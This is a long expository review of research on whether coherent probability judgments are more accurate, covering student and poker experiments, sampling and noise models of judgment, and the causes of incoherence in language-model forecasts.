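Suppose one student knows about Armstrong and another does not. When the questions come together, the second student says 0.5 for Armstrong and 0.4 for Aldrin, then notices the connection and says 0.9 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". Both students are coherent, so they get equal weight, and the group's probability for Armstrong is 0.75. When the questions are far apart, the second student has forgotten the earlier answers and says 0.6 for "Armstrong or Aldrin", which gives an incoherence score of about 0.17. Correction lowers this student's probability for Armstrong to 0.4, but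 with the exponential weights described earlier and β = 10, the student's weight falls to about 0.18. The group's probability for Armstrong rises to 0.91, so the group becomes more accurate even though the student who was guessing becomes less accurate.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. Let k be the share of people who know the answer, and let c be the share of the others who are coherent anyway. If everyone who knows is coherent, the proportion of coherent people who know the answer is

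k / [k + (1 − k)c].

Suppose 30% of people know the answer, and all of them are coherent. If 20% of the others are also coherent, then 68% of the coherent people know the answer. That figure falls to 35% if 80% of the others are coherent, and to 30%, the same as in the whole group, if all of them are. Spacing helps by reducing the share of people who are coherent among those who don't know the answer.

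If applying the rules of probability made students accurate, then putting related questions together, which makes the rules easier to apply, should not have weakened the link between coherence and accuracy. But the comparison involves only about 30 students in each version, and some of the difference could come from the students themselves. Collins and colleagues also inferred which facts students knew from the pattern of their answers, rather than measuring this separately.

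The best way to ask questions therefore depends on the route. For problems like Turtle Island, Collins and colleagues recommend making the rules as easy to apply as possible. For factual questions, they recommend spacing related questions far apart, even though this makes people contradict themselves more. Spacing the questions makes sense only if someone then corrects and weights the answers.

### Coherence on other questions

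If coherent people were better judges in general, their coherence on some questions should predict their accuracy on others. Collins and colleagues tested this by weighting students on each general-knowledge topic by their average incoherence on the other 59 topics. When related questions appeared together, the weighting produced almost no reliable improvement. When they were far apart, it helped in most cases, but the gains were small and changed erratically with group size.

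The diagnostic route explains this result. Someone who knows who first walked on the moon may know nothing about the next topic, so coherence on one topic is a weak sign of accuracy on another. The result also weakens the rival explanation that some students were both more coherent and more accurate because they were more careful or had better memories. Those students should also have been more coherent on the other 59 topics, so weighting by those topics should have worked better than it did. The small gains in the spaced version may reflect some general difference between students, but they could also arise because people who know one fact tend to know others.

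On Turtle Island, coherence on other questions was more useful. Collins and colleagues weighted people's estimates of overall frequencies, such as the share of turtles with form E, by the coherence of their conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a turtle with form E is a Bayosian. They also did the reverse. Both kinds of weighting improved accuracy in most cases, but much less than weighting estimates by their own coherence. Someone who can use Bayes's theorem for one of these kinds of estimate can probably use it for the other.

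However, the two tests were not equally hard. On Turtle Island, the other questions belonged to the same problem and used the same figures, whereas in the general-knowledge test they covered unrelated topics. Part of the difference may come from how similar the questions were. Collins and colleagues suggest weighting people by their coherence on closely related topics, which would be a fairer test. They also suggest looking at how much a person's coherence varies, because someone who understands the rules should be coherent on most topics, while someone who relies on knowledge should be coherent only on some.

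A lack of knowledge cannot easily explain all the findings on human forecasters. The questionnaire by Ho and colleagues tests how well people understand probability, not what they know about politics, yet people who did well on it also made better forecasts. This would make sense if understanding probability itself helps people forecast, or if some more general ability improves both. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation of the second kind, in which people estimate probabilities from a small sample of remembered or imagined cases.

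### Coherent but uninformed answers

Coherence can also mislead, because some people are coherent without knowing the answer. Some answer 0.5 whenever they are unsure, a habit that Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". Such answers always pass the check on a claim and its negation, and their study found that coherence weighting worked better without that check. These people fail the check on "Armstrong or Aldrin", which lowers their weight to about 0.06 when β = 10.

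People can satisfy Bayes's theorem while ignoring the information in a problem, because answering 0.5 to every question satisfies it (0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5). Four of the 2,858 people in the Turtle Island experiments did this. Their answers were perfectly coherent, but they had ignored the percentages in the problem, and their mean absolute error was about 0.25.

These four people were enough to affect the results. Among participants who had to work forwards from the frequencies of the species and genes, the most extreme weighting became less accurate as groups grew from 25 to 100. If groups are drawn at random from all 2,858 people, a group of 25 has about a 3% chance of including at least one of the four, and a group of 100 has about a 13% chance. Extreme weighting gives almost no weight to anyone who is even slightly incoherent, so someone who answered 0.5 throughout can determine the group's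 answer if nobody else in the group has solved the problem. Collins and colleagues also cite an experiment on Bayesian judgments by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, in which weighting worked best with a small number of mainly coherent judges.

Confident people who are wrong are harder to detect. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first answers 0 for Armstrong, 1 for Aldrin and 1 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". These answers are as coherent as an expert's and get the same weight, but their mean absolute error is 0.67. Someone who answers 0.5 to all three has an error of 0.44 after correction. In the general-knowledge data, the most extreme weighting tended to select people who were both coherent and certain. They were usually right, which improved average accuracy, but when they were wrong, their errors were large.

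Collins and colleagues suggest that repeating questions could help, since people who know the answer should give it again. But someone who always says 0.5 will also repeat that answer, and research on confidence suggests that people can repeat a wrong answer just as reliably. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People who chose the majority's answer were more confident than those who chose the other, even when the majority was wrong. People also repeated the majority's answer more consistently on different occasions than the minority's.

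Suppose someone chooses the same one of two answers 90% of the time. The probability that they give the same answer on any two occasions is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, whether their preferred answer is right or wrong. But they are correct 90% of the time if it is right and only 10% of the time if it is wrong. Someone who guesses at random repeats an answer only half the time and is right half the time, so the consistent person may be much more or much less accurate than the guesser. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) finds in several tasks that consistent answers are usually correct only where people tend to favour the right one. Repeating an answer is different from obeying the rules of probability, but neither distinguishes knowledge from a firmly held mistake.

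### When coherence indicates knowledge

Agreement between people can also indicate accuracy, under a similar condition. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated people whose estimates were spread around the correct value, more widely for less competent people. Groups whose estimates were closer together were more accurate, whatever the mix of competence. They also tended to be more competent, but this link ranged from very weak to very strong. Agreement was thus a better guide to accuracy than to competence, much as coherence on one topic was more useful for that topic than for others. These results assume that people err independently and without a shared bias, because people who all make the same mistake will agree on a wrong answer.

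Similarly, coherence is informative only if ignorance produces scattered answers, so that c in the formula above is well below 1. This should hold for any judge, human or not. For example, a computer program might estimate the chance of each event by counting how often it happened in a table of past data. Its probabilities would be perfectly coherent, because frequencies from one table always satisfy the rules of probability. They would stay coherent even if the table had nothing to do with the events being forecast, so their coherence is no evidence of knowledge.

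The formula also assumes that everyone who knows the answer is coherent. This is reasonable for the moon landing, where a person who knows can answer 0 or 1, but less so for forecasts, because even a well-informed forecaster is usually uncertain. They might give one candidate a 62% chance of winning an election and another 30%, then later give a 95% chance, rather than 92%, that one of the two will win. Knowing a great deal about the election does not determine the probabilities precisely enough to make them add up. This may be why, in Reyna and Lloyd's study, doctors with more expertise estimated cardiac risk more accurately but no more coherently.

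Language models that answer each question in a separate session cannot adjust one answer to fit another, so they are in a similar position to the students whose related questions were far apart. Andrews and Sarkar also asked models for several estimates in one reply, and found that coherence depends on such details of how they ask. But even in separate sessions, a model that lacks knowledge won't necessarily give scattered answers, because it could apply the same uninformative rule each time, as the counting program does. To interpret a model's coherence, a researcher therefore needs to know how often its answers agree on questions it cannot answer.

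## Effort and mental capacity as the explanation

Some people may be both more coherent and more accurate because they think harder about each question or can keep more in mind at once. Zhu and colleagues use a precise version of this idea, the sampling account, which assumes that people cannot recall a probability directly, so they remember or imagine a few cases and count how often the event happens. In this account, someone who considers more cases gives answers that are closer to the truth and contradict one another less.

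### Estimating a probability from a few cases

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the example of a fairground game in which players throw a ball to knock a coconut off a stick. To judge their chances, players can recall earlier throws or picture new ones. A player who thinks of a single throw, which succeeds, has a success rate of 100%, but it would be rash to conclude that they can never miss. The theory therefore assumes that people move their answers towards 50%, and move them further when they have considered fewer cases. A person who draws N cases, of which M are positive, states the probability

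(M + β)/(N + 2β).

The number β sets how strongly answers are pulled towards 50%. The formula works as if the person had already seen β successes and β failures before drawing any cases. Setting β = 1 treats every probability as equally likely at the start, and one successful throw then gives an answer of 2/3.

If the true probability is p, M is Np on average, and the average answer is (Np + β)/(N + 2β). Suppose someone deals three cards from a shuffled pack. All three have the same suit about 5% of the time, two suits appear about 55%, and three suits about 40%. The table gives the results for people who draw a new sample of one or ten cases for each question, with β = 1.

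| | True value | N = 1 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, one suit | 0.05 | 0.350 | 0.125 |
| Average answer, two suits | 0.55 | 0.517 | 0.542 |
| Average answer, three suits | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.417 |
| Sum of the average answers | 1 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Average gap between a person's sum and 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Using ten cases instead of one halves both the incoherence and the error. The answers contradict one another partly because each question brings different cases to mind, and partly because the formula pulls every answer towards 0.5, although three exclusive events cannot all have a probability near 0.5. The pull alone can cause incoherence, since a person who used the same single case for all three questions would still give answers that add up to 1.33. But the answers for a claim and its negation add up to 1 on average, however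 many cases the person uses, so a test that uses only such pairs does not detect the effect of the pull.

The account explains the link between coherence and accuracy only if people differ in N, the number of cases they draw. If everyone drew the same number, people would differ only by luck, and a person's coherence on some questions would not predict their accuracy on others. Even large differences in N produce only a modest correlation, because luck still matters. In a group where 70% of people draw one case and 30% draw ten, the correlation between incoherence on the three card questions and error on another three questions with the same true probabilities is about 0.25.

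### A rival explanation based on noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a different model, in which people report the proportion of positive cases without moving it towards 50%, but misread some of the cases. They sometimes count a success as a failure, or a failure as a success, with probability d. The average answer is then

(1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 1/3, an event with a true probability of 0.05 gets an average answer of 0.35, and with d = 1/12 it gets 0.125, the same averages as in the table. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater show that the two models give the same average answer for any simple event if d = β/(N + 2β). The noise model can therefore also explain the link, since people who misread fewer cases would be both more coherent and more accurate.

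Extra effort would have different effects in the noise model and the sampling account. In the noise model, a person's answers for three exclusive and exhaustive events add up to 1 + d on average. Considering more cases makes the answers steadier but does not change this average, so effort must also reduce misreading to bring the sum closer to 1. In the sampling account, considering more cases is enough, because the sum approaches 1 as the number of cases, N, grows.

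To compare the models, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater asked 59 students about English weather, including conditional probabilities such as the chance of an icy day given that it is frosty. By the rules of probability,

P(icy) = P(icy | frosty)P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty)P(not frosty).

The noise model predicts that people's answers will satisfy this rule and three similar ones on average, because the effects of misreading cancel out. The sampling account predicts that answers about closely related events will break the rules. The answers should deviate in one direction if the events are rare, such as "icy" and "frosty" weather, and in the other if they are common, such as "normal" and "typical" weather. Seven of the eight tests found significant deviations in the direction predicted by the sampling account.

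The sampling account also gave the best fit to the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of the 84 students in another experiment with less closely related events. But the choice between the models is still open. For individual answers, the sampling account did better only if the researchers assumed that people draw no more than about 17 cases. When they allowed larger samples, the two models did about equally well in one experiment, and the noise model did better in the other. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater also point out that a small change in how the noise model treats conditional probabilities would make its average predictions identical to those of the sampling account.

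### The poker experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested the link between coherence and accuracy with questions about poker. In Texas hold'em, the flop is the three shared cards that the dealer turns face up. Participants estimated how many flops out of 1,000 would be of a certain kind, such as three cards of the same suit. They had 60 seconds per question, to discourage them from calculating the answer or looking it up. The nine questions came in three sets of three, and the answers in each set should have added up to 1,000. Participants also answered nine matching questions about coloured balls in an urn, which had the same correct answers.

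The first experiment recruited people online and kept the 82 who finished and understood the set-up. Of these, 45 had never played poker and 37 had some experience. The second recruited 186 experts from the main online forum for professional players, and two thirds played almost every day. The experts were more coherent and more accurate than the others. People with some experience did not differ significantly from novices in coherence or accuracy.

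The researchers compared each person's incoherence on one set of questions with their error on a different set, so that the same judgments did not count toward both measures. There were six sets of questions about cards and balls, and pairing each with the other five gave 30 correlations per group.

| Group | Number of people | Significantly positive correlations, out of 30 | Smallest correlation that is significant |
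|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45 | 25 | about 0.29 |
| Some experience | 37 | 16 | about 0.32 |
| Experts | 186 | 27 | about 0.14 |

None of the correlations was significantly negative. The 30 results in each group are not independent, because they come from the same people, but a link this widespread is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts of significant correlations do not measure how strong the link was in each group, because even a weak correlation can be significant in a large group. The average correlations did not differ significantly between the groups.

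Two other measures of coherence gave weaker support. One counted contradictions, such as rating three of a kind as more likely than three different suits, even though three cards of the same rank always have different suits. The other compared each person's answers on matching questions about cards and balls. The average correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.06 to 0.37 across the groups, but were significant only among the experts.

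### Expertise or something more general

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that experience of poker explains the link, even though the experts did better on both scores. First, the correlation also appeared among novices. Second, it hardly changed, falling by about 0.03 at most, when the researchers adjusted for how much people had played in the past year and how well they did on a test of common gambling fallacies. Third, people did as well with balls as with cards, although expertise often fails to carry over to a task that looks different.

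The researchers consider the comparison of cards and balls their most persuasive evidence. But most participants, including 93% of the experts, noticed that the two tasks were the same or very similar, so they could have used what they knew about cards to answer the questions about balls. The 32 people across all three groups who thought the tasks were different also did equally well on both, but they are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The correlation among novices is stronger evidence, because novices have no expertise that could explain the differences between them.

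Zhu and colleagues suggest that the people who did better had more mental capacity or were more motivated, and therefore drew more cases. They simulated this by assuming that 30% of the novices and occasional players drew ten cases and the rest drew one, while 90% of the experts drew ten. The simulation reproduced the experts' advantage and the positive correlations within each group. But the researchers chose these percentages to match their results, and they claim only that the sampling account is one possible explanation of the data.

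The experiments did not measure capacity or effort directly, so other general abilities could also explain the link. For example, someone good at mathematics might work out roughly how rare three cards of one suit are, and notice that the three answers in a set must add up to 1,000. They would be more accurate and more coherent without imagining more cases than other people. The time limit makes such reasoning harder but does not prevent it.

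### Why earlier studies could have missed the link

The sampling account also predicts how strong the link between coherence and accuracy should be in other studies. Zhu and colleagues simulated the survey of economists with the same settings they had used for the poker experts. The correlation was only 0.086, and it was significant in 21% of the simulated surveys. The real survey's null result is therefore weak evidence against the account. However, the 21% depends on assuming that economists think about prostate cancer in the way the simulation assumes poker experts think about cards.

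For the snooker forecasts, the account predicted a correlation of 0.42 on the one measure free of the same-judgment confound, and the students' correlation was 0.39. For unions, it predicted 0.55, but the students' correlation was 0.22. With 35 students, the 95% confidence interval around 0.22 runs from about −0.12 to 0.52, so the prediction of 0.55 was probably too high.

The results of Reyna and Lloyd's study need a different explanation, because doctors with more expertise were more accurate but no more coherent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that experts may remember or imagine cases that are more realistic, without considering a larger number of cases. Suppose a complication affects 5% of patients, but occurs in 20% of the cases an inexperienced doctor thinks of and 5% of the cases an expert thinks of. If both draw ten cases (N = 10) and β = 1, the inexperienced doctor's average answer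 is 0.25 and the expert's is 0.125, which is much closer to the truth. But if each doctor gives probabilities for three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, both doctors' answers add up to 1.08 on average, because that sum depends only on N and β. Coherence can therefore show how many cases people consider, but not whether those cases are realistic.

### Experiments on time and attention

The most direct way to test whether effort matters is to vary how much effort people can make. In *Probability judgment and subadditivity* (Dougherty and Hunter, 2003), people's probabilities for exclusive events added up to more than the correct total, and the excess was larger when they had to answer under time pressure.

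In *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011) had people judge probabilities while doing a memory task. In their first experiment, 167 people learned how often customers at an imaginary restaurant ordered each of eight dishes. They then judged the probability of each order while remembering one, four, six or eight letters. The eight probabilities for each customer should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 262% with one letter to remember and 272% with eight, a small but significant increase.

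In the second experiment, 73 students pressed keys in response to musical tones while they made their judgments. The tones came in either a fixed order or a random one, which was meant to demand more attention. The researchers left out the two rarest dishes, so the correct total was 88%. The students' probabilities added up to 177% when the order was fixed and 192% when it was random.

Dougherty, Sprenger and their colleagues explain these results by the number of alternatives people keep in mind, whereas the sampling account uses the number of cases. In their theory, people judge how likely a dish is by comparing it with the other dishes they can think of. Over 50 days, the customer ordered the eight dishes 10, 10, 8, 8, 4, 4, 3 and 3 times. Someone who compares a dish ordered ten times with all the others gets 10/50, or 20%. Someone who thinks only of the two most common alternatives gets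 10/(10 + 10 + 8), or 36%. If people judge every dish against the two most common alternatives, their answers add up to 188%. With the four most common alternatives, the total falls to 125%.

In this theory, considering fewer alternatives inflates the probabilities but need not change their order, and the restaurant data fit this well. Extra letters made people's answers less coherent but did not significantly change how well they ranked the dishes from most to least common. The answers were already too high, and the average overestimate rose from about 20 to 21 percentage points with the extra letters. That same increase made the answers less coherent, so the larger error is not independent evidence that distraction harms accuracy.

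The sampling account is also consistent with the result. With β = 1, a drop from about 1.7 to 1.5 cases per question would raise the total from 262% to 272%. Such a small drop would probably not noticeably affect the ranking. A stronger test would use a distraction that reduces coherence much more, and would measure accuracy on separate questions.

In a third experiment by Sprenger and colleagues, 101 students did the tapping task while they learned the customers' orders, then made their judgments without distraction. Students given the harder tapping task later remembered fewer dishes, and their probabilities added up to more than those of the other students. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how many dishes the students remembered. In this experiment, a lack of attention caused incoherence by leaving people with less knowledge, so effort and knowledge are not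 entirely separate explanations.

Experiments with rewards give only indirect evidence, because they measured people's choices and did not test whether rewards make their probabilities more coherent. When one of two options is correct 70% of the time, always choosing it is the best strategy, but many people choose it only about 70% of the time. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater note that people would do this if they imagined a single case and chose the option that was correct in it. Someone who imagined three cases and chose the option that was correct in most of them would choose the better option 78% of the time. Larger rewards make people choose the better option more often, as would happen if they imagined more cases when more was at stake.

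### Memory, intelligence and motivation

The evidence on lasting differences between people is only correlational. Dougherty and Hunter found that people with more working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, gave more coherent probabilities. The link held after they adjusted for short-term memory, which only stores information. In the first restaurant experiment, the correlation between working memory and the total of people's probabilities ranged from −0.19 to −0.28, depending on the number of letters. But working memory did not predict how accurately people ranked the dishes, which is a problem for the idea that capacity produces both coherence and accuracy.

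Someone with more working memory may also know more mathematics, and that could be the real reason they are more coherent. Sprenger and colleagues argue that their distraction experiments rule this out, because remembering letters does not change what a person knows about probability. The experiments show that attention affects coherence, but mathematical knowledge could still explain part of the difference between people.

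Intelligence correlates weakly with both coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues also cite correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and broader tests of rational thinking. They report that superforecasters attempted more questions and updated their forecasts more often than other forecasters. Both habits take effort, but people may also put more effort into something they are already good at.

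Experiments have shown that time pressure and distraction make people less coherent, but not that they also make people less accurate on other questions. The sampling account can explain the link between coherence and accuracy only if they do both. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show directly that capacity and motivation are responsible.

### When accuracy and coherence conflict

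Considering more cases improves both accuracy and coherence, but some ways of becoming more accurate make people less coherent. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater argue that the pull towards 50% is one of them. Suppose a person answers the three questions about suits by imagining a single deal, in which two suits appear. Without the pull, the answers are 0 for one suit, 1 for two and 0 for three. These answers are coherent, but their mean absolute error over many such deals is 0.36. With the pull and β = 1, the answers are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These are incoherent because they add up to 1.33 instead of 1, but the mean absolute error falls to 0.20.

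This conflict arises only if people use the same case for every question. If they imagine a new deal each time, answers of 0 and 1 often contradict each other. In this case, the average gap between the sum of their answers and 1 is 0.51 without the pull and 0.33 with it. The pull then improves coherence and accuracy for the typical person, although it makes the average answers across many people add up to more than 1.

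A more accurate rule would also avoid the conflict. Someone who adds one imaginary case to each of the three outcomes, and states (M + 1)/(N + 3), answers 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the example. These answers are coherent, and their mean absolute error over many deals is 0.17, lower than with the simpler formula. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater describe a rule of this kind and suggest that people might not use it because it requires a different formula for each type of question, and outside card games a question's type is often unclear. A single rule for every question is simpler and still improves accuracy.

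The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that anyone with limited time and mental capacity will often face conflicts between accuracy and coherence. One of his examples is a simple way to judge which of two cities is larger, using clues such as whether each city has an airport. Each city gets a number for each clue, and a higher number suggests a larger city. A person goes through the clues, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one that favours one city. This is quick and never leads to circular judgments, but a single clue can outweigh all the others. A more cautious person might wait until one city is ahead by two clues.

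| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The cautious person judges city A larger than B after five clues, B larger than C after four, and C larger than A after two. These judgments cannot all be true. Thorstad still expects the cautious method to be more accurate because it uses more evidence. As the required lead grows, the method comes closer to counting all the clues, which in many situations predicts about as well as standard statistical methods. However, he does not measure the gain in accuracy, and his example breaks a rule about ordering cities, not a rule of probability.

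Thorstad argues that his view is consistent with the projection result, which guarantees that the nearest coherent probabilities are more accurate than the incoherent ones, because the theorem compares finished sets of answers and does not account for the work of producing them. A person who wants to be coherent has to change how they think, and the simplest way is often to use less information or never to reconsider. This problem matters less when a researcher corrects a few answers after a person has given them, because the correction takes the person no effort.

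The conflict matters when people use different methods. If two people use the same method, the one who puts in more effort should be both more coherent and more accurate.

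## Randomness, wording and context in model answers

A language model's answers can contradict one another for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Software chooses the words partly at random, the arithmetic behind an answer can vary slightly between requests, and a small change in the question can change the reply. When each question goes to a separate session, nothing makes the answers consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes incoherence as "the rule rather than the exception" for forecasts made this way. In its example, a model gives a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%.

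### Different answers to the same prompt

Decoding noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt. At temperatures above 0, some of it comes from the random choice of tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answers should be identical, but they often differ because of rounding. A model adds up huge quantities of numbers, and with rounding, the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

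Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes these changes in the order of addition mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The company gave one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical.

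Other technical details have similar effects. In tests described in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), the server handled every request alone, but the answers could still differ depending on whether it reused stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Across the twelve combinations, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had standard deviations of about 9 and 5 percentage points for the reasoning models and below 2 points for the other two. One different token early in a long chain of thought can change everything after it. More precise arithmetic removed almost all of the variation.

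Rounding changes a reply only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If "3" and "4" are about equally likely as the first digit after the decimal point, a tiny rounding difference can change a forecast from 0.41 to 0.35. Decoding noise may therefore leave most stated probabilities unchanged but occasionally cause a large jump.

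The noise seems to be small in some forecasting tasks. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 responses to a survey of financial executives. Differences between the survey responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in the forecasts, and differences between repeated forecasts accounted for the other 4%, so the standard deviation of the noise was about a fifth of the total. But if the forecasts were probabilities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the noise would still have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is enough to produce contradictions. Small models can be much less stable. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that they often changed their answers to repeated multiple-choice questions.

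### How much incoherence noise can cause

Suppose a model gives probabilities for A, B and "A or B", where A and B cannot both happen, and its answers are coherent apart from random errors. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap between P(A) + P(B) and P(A or B) combines three errors, so its standard deviation is √3 × 0.05, or about 0.087. The Euclidean incoherence score for a single sum of this kind is the size of the gap divided by √3. The score is therefore the absolute value of a bell-curve variable with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its average is

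0.05 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.04.

Averaging the answers from five runs divides the standard deviation by √5 and lowers the average score to about 0.018. Averaging does not shrink a stable contradiction, which is the same in every run. The table compares the average scores.

| Cause of incoherence | One run | Average of 5 runs | Average of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
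| Stable contradiction | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

A single run cannot distinguish random errors from a stable contradiction, because both give a score of 0.04, but repeated runs can.

Paleka and colleagues designed their scores to allow for noise. They give the example of a model that puts a candidate's chances at 48% in one run and 50% in another, which is no reason to dismiss the model. One of their scores measures how many standard deviations the model's answers are from those of an imaginary forecaster, who samples cases from a coherent picture of the world and reports how often the event happens in them. This forecaster resembles the people in the sampling account, except that its estimates aren't pulled towards 50%.

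### Changes in wording

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by wording or context that should not matter. Repeating a prompt cannot remove it, because every run uses the same words. Suppose the wording of each prompt shifts the answer by a fixed amount, which has a standard deviation of σ_w across prompts, and random errors have a standard deviation of σ_r. After averaging R runs of one prompt, the variance of the error is

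σ_w² + σ_r²/R.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) use formulas of the same form for test scores. In these formulas, repeated runs reduce the randomness in a model's answers but not the variation between questions. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the average incoherence score for the sum above is 0.056 after one run and 0.044 after five runs of the same prompts. Running five paraphrases of each question once each takes the same number of requests as those five runs but lowers the score to 0.025. This works only if the paraphrases shift the answer in different directions, since a bias shared by all of them would remain.

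Paleka and colleagues tested paraphrases on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They counted a pair of forecasts as inconsistent if the two differed by about as much as 0.50 and 0.60, or 0.02 and 0.06. The model failed on 56% of paraphrased questions from prediction markets and 53% of those based on news articles. It failed about as often when asked about a claim and its negation, at 58% and 52% respectively. Because the model failed so often on paraphrases, which require no rule of probability, its negation failures do not prove that it is unable to apply the rule that the two probabilities must sum to 1. Some of the failures may come from randomness in how the model generates answers, and a few paraphrases, which another model wrote, may have changed the meaning.

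Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, when they scored models by comparing the token probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the right answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

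However, average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Human markers checked 50 questions from each benchmark. The model was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all of them for 73% of these questions, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Coherence depends on individual answers, so a model with a stable test score could still contradict itself when the wording changes.

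The scoring problem also matters less when a model writes a probability as a number and a program reads it than when researchers calculate a probability from the model's tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did the latter for five open models on four sets of questions. An answer's tokens had an average probability of 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when the same answer followed a prompt asking for the model's best guess and its confidence. The prompt also raised the chance that a correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one, from 57% to 76%. Coherence calculated from token probabilities would therefore depend heavily on the text before the answer.

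Some wording effects occur even when the model has all the information it needs. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), including the word "more" or "less" in a simple question comparing numbers pushed models' answers in that direction. The requested format can also affect answers. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for several estimates with a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error on problems with a known probability by 2.75 percentage points. It also widened the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. Using the weights to average the estimates changed these figures by less than 0.1 point, so the effect came from asking for the weights.

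The order of the questions cannot affect the answers if each question goes to a separate session, but the order of the material within a prompt can. For this reason, Andrews and Sarkar listed events in random order when they asked about several at once. They cite 2022 work by Lu and colleagues on models' sensitivity to the order of examples in a prompt.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can cheaply try many prompts and report only the one that produces the result they expected. It recommends that they choose the prompts in advance and publish the results for all of them.

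### Fourteen linked questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar provide the most detailed evidence on how these causes affect coherence. They picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 cases. Most of their experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI had released shortly before those dates, so the model could not have learned the outcomes in training.

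They divided each stock's possible next-day return into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, not counting the impossible event and the certain one. They asked the model each question in a separate session, withheld the company's name, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

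The average guaranteed betting profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0015 to 0.0027. It was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in 6. These contradictions are small, since a profit of 0.0021 means the researchers could make the answers coherent by changing each by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen this model partly because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent.

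The contradictions may come from miscounting. In the earlier example from their study, the probabilities 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 days. The model seems to have counted the days in each range and made a mistake, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

Randomness seems to explain little of this incoherence. Although the temperature was 1, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the answers across runs reduced the profit only modestly. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that randomness is not the main cause, but averaging is a poor test for rare mistakes. If one answer is wrong by 1/60 in one of the five runs and all the others are coherent, the profit is 1/120 in that run and zero in the rest, an average of 1/600. Averaging the answers first shrinks the error to 1/300, but the profit is still 1/600, even though the mistake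 was random.

One such mistake in each of the 5% of answers that varied would produce an average profit of about 0.0012, more than half of the total. Using the median of the five answers would be a better test because it would remove a mistake that occurred only once.

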